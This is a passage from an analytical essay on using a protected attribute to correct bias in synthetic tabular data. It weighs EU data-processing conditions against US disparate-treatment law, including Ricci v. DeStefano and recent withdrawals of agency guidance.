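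A randomised column does not help correct bias either, because it leaves reweighing, constrained training and repair with nothing to change. A provider could include this reason in the record that the sixth condition requires.

A synthetic table that preserves the true link between S and the other columns is a more serious alternative. Someone can use it to estimate the gap and tune corrections without seeing any real person's ethnicity. But copying errors can hide part of a disparity, as they did with Xu and Zhang's ordinary GAN, and generators often copy small groups least accurately. Whether synthetic data can do this "effectively" therefore depends on the generator and the size of the group, and somebody has to check the data against real records.

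The institution that makes the table also has to fit that generator to the real S, so it must process ethnicity data even if the condition spares the table's users from doing so.

Under the other conditions, a publisher may not pass on the real S and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. Users therefore cannot run their own proxy tests, so the publisher has to test the table before release. After deleting S, it may be unable to test a new outcome or produce a table for a different population. The amendment does not specify how it applies to an institution that releases only a table. A publisher that runs its own generator may count as a provider or deployer of an AI system, but it should not assume so without legal advice.

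### Is the correction itself discrimination?

The main argument for letting publishers use S is that they cannot find or remove its effects without it, as the experiments with deleted and randomised columns showed. The EU's legislators also call bias correction a substantial public interest, because it protects people from discrimination. In addition, a publisher that corrects a generator needs S only while making the table, and lenders need not ask applicants for it.

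The main argument against using the protected attribute to correct data is that adjusting by group is itself differential treatment. In the executive order, Trump argues that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and to engage in racial balancing to avoid being sued. The Federal Trade Commission gave a similar reason for dropping its cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The order overstates the liability by describing a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination, since an employer can defend a practice by showing business necessity. But the liability does create an incentive to balance, because a company that fears a lawsuit over a gap can reduce its risk by removing the gap, whatever caused it.

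The strength of the objection depends on what the correction does. If the publisher at the bank whose staff ignore postcodes makes a direct cut, it uses S to remove a preference the staff had introduced, and two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their group. This does not seem to treat anyone worse because of ethnicity.

The full cut is more open to challenge. At the bank where diplomas count, it removes the advantage of having a diploma from the table because diplomas are more common in group 1. The 40% of group 0 who hold diplomas lose that advantage too. Someone denied a loan as a result could argue that the publisher discarded a relevant qualification because of the race of the people who tend to have it.

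Equalised-odds post-processing and reject option classification use the applicant's group to make the decision, so two people with the same score can get different decisions. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, though courts might disagree about which classifiers count as tests. In Europe, a lender that did this by ethnicity would have to justify it under the exception for positive action, which *CHEZ* describes as action by member states. EU insurers have not been allowed to set individual premiums by sex since December 2012, so they could not set them with classifiers that need the sex column to offset proxies, such as those trained on Abroshan and colleagues' tables.

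The closest American precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the firefighters' case whose exam results Feldman and colleagues used. New Haven threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough, and candidates who had done well sued. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, even though the city had discarded everyone's results. An employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An opponent of corrected tables could cite this ruling against any adjustment made to change a racial result.

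The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A publisher that corrects a table before anyone has applied for anything is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. On that reading, correcting the generator would be easier to defend than changing individual decisions, but this is an analogy from a case about an exam.

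Federal agencies have withdrawn guidance that companies could have relied on when using protected attributes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rescinded its documents on voluntary affirmative action plans, which it now considers inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. The CFPB withdrew a 2020 advisory that told lenders how to set up credit programmes for underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. An American publisher that wants to use race in a correction would face less legal risk if it first documented the discrimination in its own records, which again requires the true S.
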